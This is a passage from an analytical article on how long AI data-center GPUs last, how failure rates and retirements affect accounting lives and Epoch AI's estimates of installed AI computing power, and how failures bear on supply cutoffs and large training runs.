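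Goedecke also argues that companies could keep running older GPUs in a downturn. In his example, Nvidia's B100 supposedly uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times the work. A company with plenty of money and little spare electricity should therefore replace its A100s, but one that cannot afford B100s can keep running its A100s as long as they cover their costs. Limited electricity might shorten chips' lives in a boom, but that does not mean AI would become unaffordable afterward. A downturn could also push rents down further, but by the rough figures above, an H100 would be worth running until its rent fell to about 40 cents an hour.

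Rajgopal is right that old chips still in use do not prove that the accounting is correct or show that the investment earned enough. An A100 rented at $1.35 clearly has some economic life left, but whether it was a good investment depends on its purchase price and everything it earned before.

### What a 9% failure rate would justify

Physical failure could still shorten a GPU's accounting life if it were common enough. If every GPU failure in Meta's 9% annualized rate had been permanent and the rate stayed constant, about 58% of the GPUs would still be working after six years, and the average GPU would provide about 4.6 of its planned six years of service. An owner without a warranty might then shorten the accounting life to about five years, or keep it at six and write off GPUs as they failed. The failure rate would have to be about 27% a year for average service to fall to three years.

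Records of actual replacements give much lower failure rates. Zeoli cites records from Delta, a research cluster in Illinois, where technicians replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days. The annual rates are 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 figure is based on only two replacements. If 0.82% held for six years, 95% of the chips would survive, and failures would hardly affect the choice of accounting life. But a company that expects to replace its GPUs after four years to free up electricity could not justify a six-year accounting life even if none of them failed.

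## What GPU lifespan means for estimates of AI computing power

Nobody has a full count of the AI chips in use, so researchers estimate the total, called the installed stock, from sales. They multiply the computing power sold in each past year by the fraction of that year's chips still working, then add up the years:

installed stock = sum over past years of (computing power sold × fraction still working)

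Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is one addition or multiplication. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. The stock of computing power is the sum of the chips' peak speeds, so it measures how much work they could do rather than how much they do.

### The 2025 estimate for Nvidia chips

In early 2025 Epoch AI used this method for Nvidia's data-center chips. Nvidia does not publish sales for each model, so Epoch AI started with the company's data-center revenue and assumed that 80% came from AI chips. It divided that revenue among GPU models using a database of known AI clusters, which covers about a fifth of the spending, and used estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia had sold. It estimated their total computing power at the end of 2024 at 3.9e21 FLOP/s (3.9 billion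 trillion), equivalent to about four million H100s. That total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

This total excludes chips that the researchers assumed had failed. They used a normal distribution of lifetimes with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 91% of chips sold at the same time would still work after three years, half after five and 2% after eight. Five is roughly the geometric mean of three and nine, the lower bounds on lifespan that they took from the Titan and Llama 3 records. Neither bound is evidence that failures cluster around the fifth year, so the shape of the distribution is also a guess.

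The assumed mean lifespan had little effect on the estimate. A mean of three years gave a stock of 3e21 FLOP/s and a mean of nine years gave 4e21, with the stock growing 2.3-fold a year in both cases. Changing the assumptions about prices or installation delays had a larger effect, moving the total between 3e21 and 5e21.

The published figures don't quite follow the stated method. The total for Nvidia's Pascal generation stays at 2.2e18 FLOP/s from mid-2018 to the end of 2024, even though most of those GPUs should have dropped out of the total by then under the assumed lifetimes. This makes no practical difference, because Pascal is less than 0.1% of the stock.

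### Why fast growth hides short lives

Suppose every chip works for exactly three years. The stock is then missing only the chips sold more than three years ago. If cumulative sales grow 2.3-fold a year, those chips are 1/2.3³, or about 8%, of everything ever sold. Faster growth makes the share smaller still:

| Life of every chip | Share missing at 2.3-fold growth | At 2.5-fold | At 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
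| 1 year | 43% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 years | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 years | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 years | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |

Epoch AI reported the 3.3-fold annual rate for AI chips from all the major designers since 2022. Its newer figure is 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Both rates measure growth in the computing power sold each quarter. Cumulative sales grow at the same rate only if quarterly growth stays steady for several years.

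A fixed lifespan removes the same percentage of the stock every year, so it lowers the total without changing the growth rate. This is why growth stayed at 2.3-fold in the sensitivity test. Applying the same arithmetic to the assumed spread of lifetimes gives a stock of about 3.4e21 FLOP/s for a mean of three years and 4.0e21 for a mean of nine. The gap is about 16%, but rounding made it look larger.

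When the stock of GPUs is growing fast, its size is also little help in judging which account of GPU failure is right. Meta's interruptions would imply a failure rate of 9% a year if every one had been permanent. At 2.3-fold annual growth, a constant rate of 9% would remove about 10% of the stock, slightly more than the 8% lost if every chip died on its third birthday. The loss is larger because a constant rate also removes some of the newest chips, which make up most of the total. Only the shorter lives in Shilov's version of the claim, one to two years, would change the estimate much.

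Retiring a working chip reduces the stock just as a breakdown does. But chips no longer used for the most demanding work have not necessarily been retired. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and notes that such chips remain in wide use.

### Newer estimates do not subtract failed chips

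Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia and other large chip designers, does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* nevertheless describes the cumulative total, then more than 15 million H100-equivalents, as global computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The database's methodology puts a typical chip's life at three to six years and says the researchers left out failures "for simplicity".

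The sales figures support that shortcut for now. By the end of 2025, the designers in the database had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Only about 280,000 of these were sold in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023, according to the quarterly figures. If every chip from 2022 had failed, the total would fall by 1.4%. If every chip from 2023 had failed too, it would fall by about 8%. Some of the older chips are still running. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still at full utilization, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

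While sales are growing this fast, a delay of a few months in installing new chips affects the total computing power in use more than a difference of several years in how long they last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running. The whole difference comes from an assumed delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use.

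Peak speed also overstates how useful old chips are. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Older chips therefore provide an even smaller share of that capacity than of total FLOP/s.

### When growth slows

With constant sales, the stock settles at annual sales multiplied by average life. If the industry sold 10 million H100-equivalents every year, a six-year life would support a stock of 60 million and a three-year life only 30 million. At growth rates in between, the loss from halving the life is smaller:

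| Annual growth in computing power sold | Stock with a three-year life, as a share of the stock with a six-year life |
|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 97% |
| 2.3-fold | 92% |
| 1.5-fold | 77% |
| 1.32-fold | 70% |
| None | 50% |

The 1.32-fold row shows roughly what would happen if spending on chips stopped growing. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, so a constant budget buys about 32% more each year. At that rate, estimates that ignored retirements would soon be far too high.

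If chip sales slump, whether the stock of computing power grows could depend on how long GPUs last. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, then drop to half the previous year's total and stay there. After three years, the stock would be 84% larger than before the drop if GPUs last six years, but about 4% smaller if they last three. AI computing would disappear, as people who repeat the 2024 claim sometimes predict, only if companies almost completely stopped buying chips.

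Replacement demand also depends on growth. If chips last three years and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips that fail in a year equal only about 6% of the computing power sold that year. Once the stock stops growing, all sales are replacements, and a third of the stock needs replacing each year, compared with a sixth if chips last six years. Brightman's warning about replacing a third of all hardware annually would then be correct, if the chips actually broke.

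In *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), Kshirsagar says that companies must find the revenue to rebuild on such a scale whether chips last two years or six. This is true, but rebuilding gets cheaper over time. At the rate of improvement above, matching the computing power of chips bought for $30 billion three years earlier would cost about $13 billion. A longer chip life therefore both postpones the purchase and lowers its price.

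### When supply stops

The 2024 claim would matter most to an owner who could get no new chips at all. The table shows how much of the stock would remain if supply stopped after a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth:

| Assumption about failures | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip lasts exactly three years | 90% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean life of five years, standard deviation 1.5 | 96% | 88% | 73% | 29% |
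| Constant 9% a year | 91% | 83% | 76% | 63% |
| Constant 0.82% a year | 99% | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The last row uses the H100 replacement rate from the Delta cluster. One year after supply stops, a three-year life and a 9% annual failure rate give almost the same result, because most of the chips were new when supply stopped. After three years, the three-year life leaves no working chips, while the 9% rate leaves three-quarters of the original stock. The five-year mean also has little effect at first, but it implies far heavier losses by year five than a constant 9% rate does. Its small effect on the 2025 estimate is therefore not a good reason to use it in a study of a long embargo.

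China is the closest real case, though it is not cut off. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

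Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. If smuggling stopped, a 9% annual failure rate would leave about 500,000 of those 660,000 after three years. Losses could be higher if the owners can't get Nvidia's repair service or spare parts.

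Lifespan matters to a country with limited supply, as China's own production illustrates. Huawei sold about 130,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in late 2025. At that rate, its chips alone could sustain a stock of about 1.6 million with a three-year life or 3.2 million with a six-year life. China's total at the end of 2025 was above the first figure and well below the second. These figures are not a forecast, because Huawei's chips may not last as long as Nvidia's, or may last longer, and its output may grow.

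Failures matter much less for a country's position relative to its rivals. If rivals' stocks grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be almost 16 times as large after three years. A country that started level with them and then bought nothing would fall to about 6% of their computing power even if none of its chips failed, and to about 5% if 9% failed each year. Long-lived chips would still let it run its existing AI systems.

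### Failures and the size of training runs

Temporary faults can interrupt a training run without ending a GPU's life, so whether failures limit the size of a run is a separate question from how long GPUs last. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses Meta's 419 interruptions to estimate a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every half hour, and a run on a million would have one every three minutes.

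Engineers deal with this by regularly saving the model's progress in a checkpoint. More frequent saves take more time but reduce the work that must be repeated after each failure. For Llama 3, Epoch AI calculates that the best interval was about four minutes. With each save taking 2.5 seconds, saving and repeated work would together take up about 2.1% of the training time. The formula leaves out the time needed to reload the model, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly five minutes. With a failure every three hours, reloading would add nearly 3%.

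If the Llama 3 setup stayed the same and only the number of GPUs grew, failures would overwhelm the run at around 70 million GPUs. Keeping the copies in other GPUs' memory would raise the limit to about 560 million, and if models grew along with the clusters, there would be no practical limit, according to the analysis. A million-GPU cluster, made up of 125,000 eight-GPU machines, would also need only about 480 spare machines if each repair took a day.

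This conclusion would hold even if the 2024 claim were true. If half of all GPUs failed within two years at a steady rate, adding those failures to Meta's interruptions would triple the failure rate. The time lost to saving progress and repeating work grows only with the square root of that rate, so it would rise from 2.1% to about 3.6%.
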